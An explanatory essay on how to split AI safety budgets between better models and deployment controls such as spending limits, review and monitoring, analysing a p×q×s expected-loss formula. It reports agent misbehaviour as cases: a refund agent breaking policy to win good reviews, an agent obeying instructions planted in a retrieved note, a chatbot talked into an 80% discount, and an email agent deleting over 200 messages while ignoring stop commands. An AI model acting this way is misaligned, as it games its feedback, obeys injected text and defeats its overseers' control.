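# Deployment controls and model improvement: how AI safety spending is divided

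## What are the two kinds of safety spending?

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which are language models with access to software tools. An agent can approve a loan, change a program or pay a customer, often without anyone checking the individual decision. An organisation that runs one can spend money on safety in two broad ways. It can pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, or for controls that reduce the damage a mistake does, such as permissions, spending limits, monitoring, human review and a way of undoing actions. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) argues that organisations currently spend too much on the model and too little on the controls around it.

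### The path of a wrong refund

An online shop might use an AI customer-service agent to answer questions about its returns policy, look up orders and send refunds through its payment system. The agent could refund an order that the policy does not cover.

The error starts in the model and can have several causes. The model may misread the policy. A persistent customer may argue it into a concession, as apparently happened to a small British business. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* relays an unverified Reddit post about a customer who haggled a chatbot up from a 25% discount to 80% on an order worth more than £8,000. Feedback can also lead a model to break the policy. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, citing CNBC, describes a customer-service agent, found by IBM, that had begun approving refunds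 outside the policy because those refunds brought in good reviews. The model may also act on text in a retrieved note that is phrased as an instruction, as in a teaching example from *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later framework for evaluating AI systems in use. Better training, or testing that feeds back into training, might have prevented any of these errors, and no later safeguard would then have been needed.

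A model cannot move money by itself, though. It sends a request to the refund tool, and software on the shop's server can reject any request above a limit, whatever the model has written. In Srivastava's example, which uses invented counts to illustrate a procedure, 3 of 20 planted notes lead to a request above the agent's limit. After the fictional shop adds an independent authorisation service, the notes still produce over-limit requests, but none of 60 forced attempts ends in a payment. Srivastava points out that even if these counts were real, zero out of 60 would be compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

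The shop can also hold larger refunds until a member of staff approves them, which stops the error if that person checks the order. A daily cap on refunds limits the total loss, though it will not stop the first wrong payment. If the model misreads the same clause for every customer who writes in, a cap can keep the loss to an afternoon's takings instead of a month's.

Even after the money reaches the customer's account, the shop can still notice the mistake and try to get the money back. Srivastava's fictional shop runs a daily report that compares attempted refunds with completed ones. Speed matters because a mistake is harder to reverse once someone has relied on it. The British shop owner noticed the discounted order and tried to cancel it, but the customer threatened to take him to the small claims court.

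A *failure* is an output or action that is wrong or outside the system's authority, even if no one is harmed. *Harm* is the damage a failure may cause. An over-limit request that the server rejects is a failure without harm. *Model improvement* is spending meant to make the model itself fail less often. It includes training, alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers and users intend), robustness work, and testing whose results are used in training. A *deployment control* works without relying on the judgment of the model it guards. It restricts the system's actions, contains their effects, or helps people notice harm sooner. The server-side limit, the staff approval, the daily cap and the daily report are deployment controls.

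### Expected loss as a product

Srivastava and Sah combine these ideas in a short formula:

**expected loss per decision = p × q × s**

- **p** is the probability that a decision is a failure. The developer, who builds the model, has most control over it.
- **q** is the probability that a failure, once it has occurred, leads to harm. The deployer, who puts the model to work in a particular setting, has most control over it.
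- **s**, the severity, is the average loss when harm occurs. It depends mainly on which decisions the deployer hands over and how much each one can commit.

Srivastava and Sah assign p to developers and q to deployers, and suggest this split as a basis for dividing liability. It is only a rule of thumb, because one firm may play both roles and developers who sell access to their models run many controls themselves. Control over a factor also doesn't settle who pays. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a bereavement refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline, as deployer, to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. A cap on a refund tool would not have prevented the harm, which came from a false statement rather than a payment.

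Srivastava and Sah write q as P(H|F,A), the probability of harm given a failure and the automation level, A. The automation level runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the system acts without a human deciding, approving or being able to intervene in time. They set A to the highest of three scores, which rate who has authority over the decision, how hard it is for a human to override the system, and how slowly failures come to light. A refund agent that needs approval for every payment scores 0.5 on decision authority, but if the shop checks its refunds only once a quarter, slow detection could still push A close to 1. This rule is fairly severe, because adding an approval step does not lower A while detection remains the highest score. Srivastava and Sah mention averaging or multiplying the scores as alternatives and leave the choice to future data.

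If there is no loss without harm, expected loss equals the probability of harm times the average loss when harm occurs. The probability of harm is the probability of harm that follows a failure plus the probability of harm that arises without one. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm requires failure, so the second term is zero and the probability of harm is p times q.

They also assume that p does not depend on A, which lets the deployer treat the two factors as separate purchases and change A without expecting p to change. The multiplication would still hold without this assumption if p were measured at the automation level in use. Srivastava and Sah concede that the assumption may not hold. Firms may test highly automated systems more thoroughly, which would lower p, or such systems may handle so many more decisions that unusual cases turn up more often. Srivastava's later paper drops the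 assumption. In that paper, A stands for the whole configured system, including prompts, tools and permissions, and p may vary with it.

The first paper also shows that q is easier to measure if every failed output that takes effect causes harm. In that case, q is the probability that a failed output takes effect, which a deployer can influence directly through detection speed, override capability and shutdown time. This condition is rather strong for refunds, because the shop can sometimes reverse a wrong payment on the same day at little cost.

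Srivastava gives a numerical illustration of the three factors, for a fictional agent with severity in arbitrary currency units:

| Configuration | p | q | s | Expected loss per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No independent containment | 0.04 | 0.80 | 60 | 1.92 |
| With a server-side limit check | 0.04 | 0.01 | 70 | 0.028 |
| With the limit check and reduced authority | 0.03 | 0.005 | 60 | 0.009 |

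The limit check cuts q by a factor of 80 without changing the failure rate. Average severity rises because the harms that still get through are the larger ones. To reach the same expected loss by improving the model alone, the developer would have to reduce p from 0.04 to about 0.0006. These values are invented, and different ones could make improving the model the cheaper option. Halving p and halving q reduce expected loss equally, so the choice depends on what each halving costs.

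### The claim that practice has the balance wrong

Besides their formula, Srivastava and Sah make an empirical claim that current practice misallocates safety spending, "tending to over-invest in model improvement and under-invest in oversight architecture". They reason that q is high in highly automated systems, which raises the return on reducing it. Later in the paper they describe current practice more strongly, saying that it "overwhelmingly" directs validation resources at p.

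The paper offers no spending data for either statement, such as budgets, staffing figures or a survey of firms. It is explicitly theoretical and leaves empirical validation to future work. The research it proposes would use incident records to test whether more automation goes with more harm, which would not show where the money goes. The under-investment claim depends on both a fact about current spending and a judgment about what spending would be best, and the paper's mathematics bears only on the judgment.

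The paper is also somewhat unclear about which spending it counts. The budget in its model is a "validation budget", and validation ordinarily means checking a model, but "model improvement" also includes training. A firm could spend heavily on training and very little on validation, so whether it over-invests in p depends on how much of its training spending counts as safety spending.

### Where the division blurs

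The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts safety measures in a way that roughly matches the two kinds of spending. Its first two categories change the model, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, for example, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Two more categories cover detecting and blocking bad outputs, and restricting who can use a model and what it can touch. (A fifth, which includes sharing information with governments and other outsiders, fits neither side.)

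Several of the detection measures are themselves models. A developer can prompt a language model to flag another model's harmful inputs and outputs, and may even use a second copy of the model being screened. Such a classifier is a deployment control because it operates outside the acting model's judgment and lowers q. But its reliability depends on training, so the same research could improve both the agent and the classifier. Linear probes are harder to categorize. They are small classifiers that check a model's internal computations for patterns associated with deception or harmful content. They still count as controls because the probe's score, not the model's answer, triggers the intervention, but they usually need retraining for every new version of the model.

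A control made from the same model as the agent can be weak. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes small office shops run by an AI shopkeeper, a version of Claude. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a second agent as "CEO", whose approval the shopkeeper needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, the CEO agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic observes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they used the same underlying model. This is a common-cause failure, where a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. A reviewer that makes the same errors as the agent does little to improve q, however often it reviews. The shopkeeper also had no access to a payment interface when buying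 stock, so every purchase had to go through a human, a restriction that did not rely on any model's judgment.

The opposite case is a model trained to ask before acting. The money goes into training, so this is model improvement, but the benefit comes through q. The model may be just as wrong about the refund, but a person now has a chance to say no. It would be reasonable to classify this spending by its effect and call it a control. The argument for classifying it by where the mechanism sits is that a habit inside the model can fail along with the model.

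An incident with an email agent shows the risk, although the safeguard in that case was a typed instruction rather than training. *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, a TechRadar column by an employee of the software vendor Kore.ai, describes how Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and when the software compressed the older part of the agent's working text to make room, the instruction was lost. The agent deleted or archived more than 200 emails while she sent stop commands from her phone, and halted only when she killed the process at her computer. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, remarks that her instruction was the oversight mechanism.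 It looked like an approval step, but it was not a deployment control because it relied on the model to carry it out. Withholding the agent's permission to delete emails would have been a deployment control.

Controls can also lower p. In the last row of Srivastava's table, the deployer reduces the agent's authority, and the failure rate drops from 0.04 to 0.03 with no change to the model. This is plausible, since an agent with fewer tools has fewer ways to go wrong. The two kinds of spending therefore do not map perfectly onto the two factors, and any figure for how much an organisation spends on each will depend partly on how spending is classified.

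### Harm without failure

The assumption that harm requires failure excludes two kinds of loss, which Srivastava's later paper treats separately. The first comes from intended behaviour. Suppose the shop's refund policy is unfair to some customers and the agent applies it perfectly. No failure occurs, so the expected loss doesn't depend on p and is the probability of that harm times its severity. A more accurate model would apply the unfair policy more consistently. Monitoring for harmful effects, rather than technical errors, might still reveal the problem.

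The second is misuse, where someone uses the system for a purpose it was not meant for, such as when a thief claims refunds through a stolen account. Srivastava writes this loss as the probability of an attempt, times the probability that the attempt succeeds against the controls, times severity. The probability of an attempt rises when a system becomes known for paying out.

The line between misuse and failure depends on how precisely someone has specified the agent's job. If the agent may refund only the genuine account holder, then paying the thief is a failure and the formula applies. If the specification requires only that the account be logged in, the agent did its job and the refund is misuse. Model improvement can help against misuse, since developers train models to refuse suspicious requests, and so can identity checks and limits on access. A lower failure rate doesn't help when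 the agent correctly follows an unfair policy, so the formula probably understates the value of deployment controls in that case.

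## How should a fixed safety budget be divided?

An organisation with a fixed safety budget has to decide how much to spend on the model and how much on the controls around it. Srivastava and Sah treat this as a minimisation problem, and they use their solution, Proposition 3.8, to argue that current practice divides the money wrongly. The proposition is standard economics and is correct, but it supports only a weaker conclusion than the one they draw.

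### The rule for the next dollar

Suppose the organisation spends x dollars on the model and y dollars on controls, where x + y equals the budget. The failure probability p falls as x rises, and the propagation probability q, the chance that a failure leads to harm, falls as y rises. Severity s stays fixed. The organisation wants to minimise p × q × s.

Now move one dollar from controls to the model. The extra model spending lowers p a little, and each point off p is worth q × s, because that is what a failure costs on average. The missing control spending raises q a little, and each extra point of q costs p × s. If the gain is larger than the cost, the organisation should move the dollar, and it should keep moving dollars until the two are equal:

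**q × s × (fall in p from the next model dollar) = p × s × (fall in q from the next control dollar)**

This is Proposition 3.8 without its two unit prices, which drop out when both kinds of spending are measured in dollars. The organisation should divide the budget so that the last dollar spent on each side cuts expected loss by the same amount.

Dividing both sides by the expected loss, p × q × s, makes the rule simpler:

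**(fall in p) ÷ p = (fall in q) ÷ q**

The best split depends only on the percentage by which the next dollar cuts each probability, not on severity or the starting levels of p and q. A dollar that takes p from 4% to 3.96% is worth as much as one that takes q from 80% to 79.2%, because each cuts expected loss by 1%. A bank and a toy shop that face the same percentages should split the same budget identically, though the bank will presumably want a larger budget.

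The organisation can therefore apply the rule without knowing s. It can estimate the percentage by which a control cuts q by forcing the same failures with the control off and then on. Srivastava gives a hypothetical test in which 12 of 40 forced failures cause harm without the control and 1 of 80 with it. These rates imply that the control cuts q by 96%. Because the samples are small, Srivastava compares the highest plausible rate with the control on to the lowest plausible rate with it off, which supports a cut of only 59%. Neither paper estimates this percentage for a real system or the cost of achieving it.

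### Does a high q favour controls?

Srivastava and Sah argue that the best division shifts towards controls when q is high, as in highly automated systems, because "the marginal return from reducing it is proportionally higher", but this conclusion does not follow.

In a system with a p of 3% and a severity of $50,000, reducing q by one percentage point saves $15 per decision (0.03 × 0.01 × $50,000), whether q starts at 85% or 15%. Reducing p by one percentage point saves $425 when q is 85% but only $75 when q is 15%. A higher q therefore makes improving the model more valuable but does not change the value of reducing q by a point. The same is true of the unsimplified equation, because q appears on the model's side. Elsewhere in the paper, Srivastava and Sah themselves give the value of reducing q as proportional to p × s, which does not depend on q.

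They may mean percentage cuts, which would fit the word "proportionally". A 10% cut in q saves more when q is high, at $127.50 per decision when q is 85% and $22.50 when it is 15%. But a 10% cut in p saves the same amounts, so both returns rise together and the best division does not change.

The intuition behind the claim is still reasonable. If q is high because nobody has spent anything on controls, the cheap and effective ones are probably still available. But then the reason to buy controls is that they have been neglected, and the level of q is only a rough sign of that neglect. A chatbot that gives customers false information may have a high q because people act on the answer at once, and no affordable control would do much about that. A system can also have a low q despite neglected controls, if most of its failures are harmless anyway.

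Srivastava and Sah later make the related claim that directing validation money at p is efficient only when q is already near its minimum. By their own rule, it is efficient whenever the first dollar spent on controls would reduce q by a smaller percentage than the last dollar spent on the model reduces p. That happens when q cannot fall much further, but also when controls are expensive or the model is improving quickly.

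### Neglected controls and diminishing returns

A corrected version of the inference would be that the next dollar should go to deployment controls if an organisation has neglected them and if spending on both controls and model improvement has diminishing returns.

Suppose that spending x units on the model reduces p from p0 to p0/(1 + x), and spending y units on controls reduces q from q0 to q0/(1 + y). One unit then halves the starting probability, and two units cut it to a third. If an organisation has spent seven units on the model and none on controls, p is an eighth of its starting value. One more unit on the model would reduce p to a ninth of its starting value, which cuts expected loss by 11%. Spending that unit on controls instead would halve q and cut expected loss by 50%.

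| Units on the model | Units on controls | Expected loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 11.1% |
| 7 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0% |

With eight units to spend, an even split is best whether q0 is 0.9 or 0.1. About two-thirds of the gain comes from moving the first unit.

The two curves in this example are identical, which is convenient but not very realistic. Beyond some point, more spending may not improve controls. Srivastava divides monitoring into three steps: detecting a failure, acting in time, and containing it. If d, t and c are the probabilities of these steps, each given that the previous one succeeded, q falls to q0 × (1 − dtc). Suppose action comes in time for half of the detected failures and contains 80% of those. Then even perfect detection leaves q at 60% of its starting value.

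The formula is somewhat fragile because it assumes, among other things, that contained failures do no harm and that missed failures are as likely to cause harm as failures were before monitoring. If the monitor mostly catches harmless failures, the formula overstates the protection.

If the worked example includes a floor of 60%, y units of control spending bring q to q0 × (0.6 + 0.4/(1 + y)). The first control unit cuts expected loss by 20%, which still beats the 11% available from the model. A second control unit would cut it by only 8%, so the next unit should go to the model. The second control unit does not match another unit spent on the model until the model has had ten units.

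Human review can also have a floor, a rate of missed defects that more spending does not reduce. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants were often highly confident even when they had missed defects that gave no visible sign. More hours of the same checking might not help much. The model can have a floor too, if some of its errors would remain after any training the developer can afford. That would be a reason to spend more on deployment controls instead.

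"Diminishing returns" also needs a stricter meaning than Srivastava and Sah give it. They require only that p and q fall as spending rises, and their proof finds a point where the two sides balance without checking that it is a minimum. Suppose each unit of spending lowers either p or q by a tenth of its starting value. With eight units, an even split leaves both probabilities at 60% of their starting values and expected loss at 36% of its starting value. This split satisfies Proposition 3.8 but is the worst possible division, because putting all eight units on either side leaves expected loss at 20%.

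A fixed step is a growing percentage of whatever remains. Fixed steps could easily occur in practice, for example if each extra dollar of monitoring stops the same number of additional failures. Even if returns shrink in absolute terms, the balanced division may not be best. If each unit spent on the model removes 30% of the remaining p and each unit spent on controls removes 20% of the remaining q, the whole budget, however large, should go to the model. The balanced division is reliably best only if the percentage cuts shrink as spending grows.

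### The credit-underwriting example

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the proposition with a hypothetical bank that uses AI to decide on loan applications. The system handles 1,000 applications a month and fails on 3% of them. A failure that leads to harm costs the bank an average of $50,000 in fines, legal costs and damage to its reputation. They compare a fully automated version with one in which people review every approval above $10,000.

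| | Fully automated | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Expected loss per decision | $1,275 | $225 |
| Harmful failures per month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |
| Cost of review per month | none | $100,000 |

Review reduces expected loss by $1,050,000 a month, or about 82%. After paying for the reviewers, the bank is $950,000 better off, 9.5 times the cost of the review.

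On these figures, review is clearly worth buying, and reviewers would pay for themselves even if they only brought q down from 0.85 to about 0.78. But Srivastava and Sah say the example illustrates that reducing q can be worth far more than reducing p at the same cost. The example can't show which is the better purchase, because it compares review with doing nothing and they never price a reduction in p. To reach $225 per decision without reviewers, the developer would have to cut the failure rate from 3% to about 0.53%. If that would cost $2 million a month, review is far cheaper, but if switching to a newer model would do it for $50,000 a month, the bank should switch.

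Srivastava and Sah also assume that reviewers catch 85% of failures. If reviewers caught half of them, the monthly saving would be $525,000 and the return 4.25 times the cost. If they caught 30%, the return would be 1.25 times the cost. In the later paper, Srivastava gives human oversight no credit until someone has measured it by planting errors under a realistic workload.

The assumed 85% looks high for the arrangement in the example, because the reviewers see only approvals above $10,000 and so cannot catch a wrongful refusal or a bad small loan. Srivastava and Sah also set the automation level at 0.1 for the reviewed version, which is odd because their own scoring rule gives at least 0.5 to any system in which a human only approves what the machine has decided.

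*Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI*, a version of the framework for finance, states the uncertainty more openly. It estimates the return on oversight for Knight Capital's 2012 trading-software failure at 0.8 to 11.7 times, depending on which plausible parameters are used.

### How one purchase changes the value of the other

Suppose the bank has hired its reviewers, and the developer now offers a model that fails half as often. Halving p would save $112.50 per decision, or $112,500 a month, whereas without reviewers it would have saved $637.50 per decision, or $637,500 a month. A better model at $300,000 a month would therefore be worth buying before the bank hires reviewers but not afterwards. Similarly, if the bank had bought the model with the 0.53% failure rate first, the same reviewers would save about $185,000 a month instead of $1,050,000.

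Economists would call the two purchases substitutes at the margin, because more of either lowers the money value of the other. This may look inconsistent with the earlier rule, in which the levels of p and q made no difference. But halving p halves the expected loss in both cases, and the reviewed bank simply has less loss left to halve. The percentages determine how to divide a given budget, while the dollar amounts determine how large the budget should be. (All of this holds the automation level fixed. A bank that reacts to a better model by dismissing its reviewers changes q as well.)

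In information security, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best investment is never more than about 37% of the expected loss it protects against. It is often far less, because the last vulnerabilities are the most expensive to remove. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to controls on what AI agents do, and concludes that an organisation that spends more is over-insuring. For the fully automated bank, the ceiling would be about $469,000 a month, so $100,000 of review is well below it.

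The 37% ceiling holds only where spending reduces risk along the kind of curve that Gordon and Loeb assume. A control with a large fixed cost may not fit that curve, such as a new authorisation system that has no effect until it is finished and then a large one. If a $600,000 control reliably removed $1.2 million of monthly losses, the bank should buy it, even though it costs half of what it saves.

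### Self-protection and self-insurance

Dividing a safety budget resembles the much older problem of how much to spend on making a loss less likely and how much on making it smaller. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Ehrlich and Becker (1972) called the first self-protection and the second self-insurance. A flood barrier is self-protection, while moving electrical equipment upstairs is self-insurance because a flood then does less damage.

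Whether a deployment control counts as self-protection or self-insurance depends on whether the event in question is the failure or the harm it causes. If the event is the failure, model improvement is self-protection because it makes failures rarer, and controls are self-insurance because they lower q × s, the average loss per failure. If the event is the harm, many controls are self-protection too. An approval step, for example, makes harm less likely, as a better model does. Only measures that shrink a loss that still happens, such as a cap on refunds or a way of reversing most of a bad transaction, then count as self-insurance. Chong (2026), in *Strategic Risk Reduction*, classifies cybersecurity measures this way, with access controls and monitoring as self-protection and backups and disaster recovery as self-insurance.

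The labels do not affect expected loss, which is the product of all three factors. They matter to an organisation that would rather face a 10% chance of losing $100,000 than a 1% chance of losing $1 million, even though the expected loss is $10,000 in both cases.

The best-known results in this literature concern ordinary insurance, and Ceci and Cretarola (2025) summarise them in *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach*. Market insurance and self-insurance (limiting the size of a loss) are substitutes, so people self-insure more when premiums rise. Market insurance and self-protection (reducing the chance of a loss) can be complements, in which case people do less to prevent a loss when premiums rise. According to Ceci and Cretarola, later work with a different measure of risk found no such complementarity. These results would be relevant to a deployer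 considering insurance against its agent's mistakes, but they don't show how to choose between two precautions, which is the problem here.

More recent models include that choice. Ceci and Cretarola study a risk-averse person who can spend on both precautions and who gives a large loss more weight than its share of the average. Chong considers a loss that either happens or doesn't, with no insurance available, and finds that the best combination of the two precautions depends on how the organisation measures risk.

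One common measure is Value-at-Risk. At the 99% level, it is the loss that the organisation will stay within 99% of the time. Chong proves that anyone who uses this measure should buy only self-protection, only self-insurance, or neither. Once the probability of the loss is below 1%, the measure is zero however large the loss is, so there is no reward for making the loss smaller. Tail Value-at-Risk instead averages the worst 1% of outcomes, so both the probability and the size of a rare loss count, and a mixture of self-protection and self-insurance can be best.

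However, the mixture is harder to find. Chong shows that multiplying probability by size can make the problem non-convex, even for this simple loss. Several divisions may then balance the marginal conditions, and some may be poor. The product p × q has the same structure, which is why the even split in the earlier example could satisfy Proposition 3.8 and still be the worst choice.

Chong also lets the cost of one precaution depend on how much the organisation buys of the other, whereas Srivastava and Sah add the two costs together. For AI systems, buying more of one could make the other more or less expensive. If the same engineers must build the controls and improve the model, more of one makes the other more expensive. A detailed log of the agent's actions makes both cheaper, because the deployer can use it for monitoring and the developer can use it to find errors to train against. So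 the two kinds of spending could be complements in their costs even if they are substitutes in their benefits.

### Ruinous and irreversible losses

Minimising expected loss is a sensible goal for harms that are small, frequent and independent, because these average out over time. It is a poor guide when failures happen together, when a single loss could destroy the organisation, or when the damage cannot be undone.

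In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper, Federal Reserve System staff members Nagaraj and Lee (2026) break the expected harm from AI agents into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how far it can reach. They then simulate 500,000 customer sessions using illustrative numbers. In 3% of sessions, an attack makes harmful actions more likely, recovery harder and the agent's reach wider, all at once. Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average is $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. One session in a thousand loses more than $373,000, and attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

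The formula p × q × s still holds, provided that q is based on the failures that occur in use and s on the harms that follow them. An organisation that measures q when there are no attacks will get too low a figure, because attacks cause many of the failures and weaken the controls at the same time.

Running more agents doesn't necessarily smooth out the losses either. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that a single agent would need $2,245 of protection to cover recoverable losses at the 99% level, while 256 independent agents would need $153 each. If the 256 agents share one underlying model, they would need $782 each, because they tend to fail together.

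Expected loss also doesn't show whether a firm could go bankrupt. A system that loses $1,000 every day has the same expected loss as one that loses $10 million on one day in 10,000. A firm with $5 million in reserve and a healthy income can absorb the daily loss, but the $10 million loss would bankrupt it. Halving the probability of that loss wouldn't make it any smaller, so it would only halve the risk of bankruptcy. An enforced cap on the total amount the agent can commit could remove that risk.

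Srivastava therefore separates expected loss from stressed loss, which is the loss in a stated severe scenario, with no assigned probability. Good average figures can't replace an assessment of the severe case. For example, monitoring might catch nearly every failure in an ordinary week but be useless when hundreds arrive in an hour and overwhelm the staff who respond to alerts.

The choice between Value-at-Risk and the average of the worst outcomes also matters here. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, with no containment, the 99% Value-at-Risk is about $17,000, while the average of the worst 1% of sessions is about $166,000. As review and recovery improve, Value-at-Risk drops below their $2,500 limit, but the average of the worst 1% stays above it because a few irreversible transfers of around $80,000 still get through.

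Money cannot compensate for some losses. Cook and Graham studied this problem for irreplaceable goods in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, building on work by Ehrlich and Becker. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar point about agents. A bank can hold capital against bad loans because later income makes up for earlier losses, but no reserve can make leaked data private again. There is also no agreed dollar value for an exposed customer record, so a single figure for expected loss contains a hidden value judgement.

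Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works for irreversible harm. By prevention they mean making the action structurally impossible, for instance by removing the agent's ability to send irrevocable payments, so it is a deployment control rather than a model improvement.

They prove that no amount of review or rollback can meet a strict limit on irreversible losses, but this partly follows from their assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible action. Their simulation is more informative because it lets reviewers block such actions. In the simulation, review lowers the chance of an irreversible catastrophe to about 0.066% per session, and further review does not reduce it. That rate meets a limit of one in 1,000, but at a million sessions a year it still means about 660 catastrophes.

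Model improvement has the same difficulty, since a better model can still fail and someone has to establish how often. By Srivastava's figures, being 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and being as confident that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million.

This is a better argument for controls than the one from a high q, but it is narrower, because it supports taking dangerous permissions away from the agent and gives no particular reason to hire more reviewers. For harm of this kind, the organisation should first decide which actions the agent must never be able to take and remove the permissions that allow them. It should then divide the remaining budget according to how much safety each additional dollar buys. Removing a permission may use very little of the safety budget but make the agent much less useful, since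 a refund agent with no access to payments can't pay refunds.

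## Is most safety effort spent on models, and why?

No AI developer or deployer appears to publish accounts that divide its safety spending between the model and the controls around it. Anyone checking Srivastava and Sah's claim that practice favours the model has to use indirect evidence, mainly research papers, staff numbers and surveys. This evidence suggests that researchers study models much more than controls, and that many companies using AI agents have weak controls, but it does not show how much anyone spends on models or controls.

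The right split of a safety budget depends on how much the next dollar would achieve if spent on the model or on deployment controls. Spending figures alone would not show this, and a firm that puts nine-tenths of its safety budget into the model might still have the balance right.

### What researchers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dating from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help classify the papers and counted 1,178 as work on safety and reliability, including 383 from the companies. They found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing, most of it before release.

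They also searched titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital", "financial", "persuasion" and "hallucination". Papers on these high-stakes uses and behaviours made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, so it does not mean that 96% of their safety research was about models. The 4% can also include model improvement, since a paper on training a model to flatter its users less would count.

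Only four papers in Strauss and colleagues' database deal with moderation and filtering, which are deployment controls. However, they left out system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, which is where a company would normally describe its safeguards.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, covers far more papers. Its main subject is how rarely safety research considers harm to Black communities, but its counts are also useful here. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Of these, 2,182 were about safety.

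| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.8% |
| Control (containing a model that may be working against its users) | 2 | 0.1% |

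Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. But interpretability and red-teaming can serve deployment controls as well as model improvement, since a probe that reads a model's internal computations can trigger a block, and an attack can test a filter as well as a model. A fairer comparison is between the 525 papers on alignment training and adversarial robustness and the 144 on safeguards, monitoring and control. By that count, work on models outnumbers work on controls by more than three to one. Only 0.8% of the safety papers use evidence from deployed systems.

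Silva deliberately defines safety narrowly, to cover highly capable systems and threats such as misuse and loss of control, and classifies work on the reliability of narrower or already deployed models separately. The ten conferences also leave out the main computer security conferences, where researchers working on permissions or isolated test environments are more likely to publish. Both choices probably lower the count for controls.

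The number of papers is a poor measure of spending. A training run that costs millions of dollars may lead to one paper or none. An engineer who adds a spending limit to a refund tool has nothing new to publish, even if the limit prevents large losses. Companies may also keep valuable work to themselves. Strauss and colleagues see some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

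Research on deployment is also different from spending on controls. A probe is a deployment control, but researchers can develop one entirely in a laboratory. A study of a chatbot's errors in a real hospital may lead only to better training. The two publication studies are fairly good evidence that academic and company researchers find models more interesting to write about, but much weaker evidence about budgets.

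### Staff and budgets

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Mint column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion, gives an outside estimate of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety, about 3% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

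The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants (people paid for reporting flaws), but it could not find staff whose safety work isn't publicly visible. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the numbers too low, but none supplied its own figure. Anthropic objected that safety was part of all its key teams' work.

Glass.ai counted people who align models with human values together with people who keep systems secure, so its estimate of 373 safety staff covers both model improvement and deployment controls. If the estimate is roughly right, it suggests that safety staff are few compared with other staff. Developers might then be under-funding both kinds of safety work, which is a different complaint from Srivastava and Sah's.

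One of the few public numbers for safety spending comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team and said it would use 20% of its computing power for safety research. It dissolved the team within a year. Most of that research would presumably have counted as model improvement, but we can't tell from the promise how much OpenAI spent.

According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, its largest expense. Anthropic uses computing power to develop models and run them for customers, and presumably also to run the classifiers that screen customers' requests. The computing and infrastructure figure therefore combines model improvement, deployment controls and a great deal of work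 unrelated to safety.

Some spending on controls may sit in developers' sales budgets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that sales and related work grew within a year from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the growth was in technical roles that help clients deploy AI, and setting up an agent for a client can include deciding which data and tools it may use.

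### Surveys of access controls

Surveys of organisations that use AI provide the most direct evidence of weak controls. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites two. In IBM's 2025 survey, 97% of organisations that reported an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, 79% reported that agents created hard-to-monitor access routes, and only 22% applied access-control frameworks consistently.

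IBM and the Cloud Security Alliance both benefit when companies worry about security. IBM sells security software and consulting, and the Alliance is an industry association that sells training and has security vendors among its members. Their numbers may still be accurate, but the two organisations chose the questions and decided what counted as a proper control.

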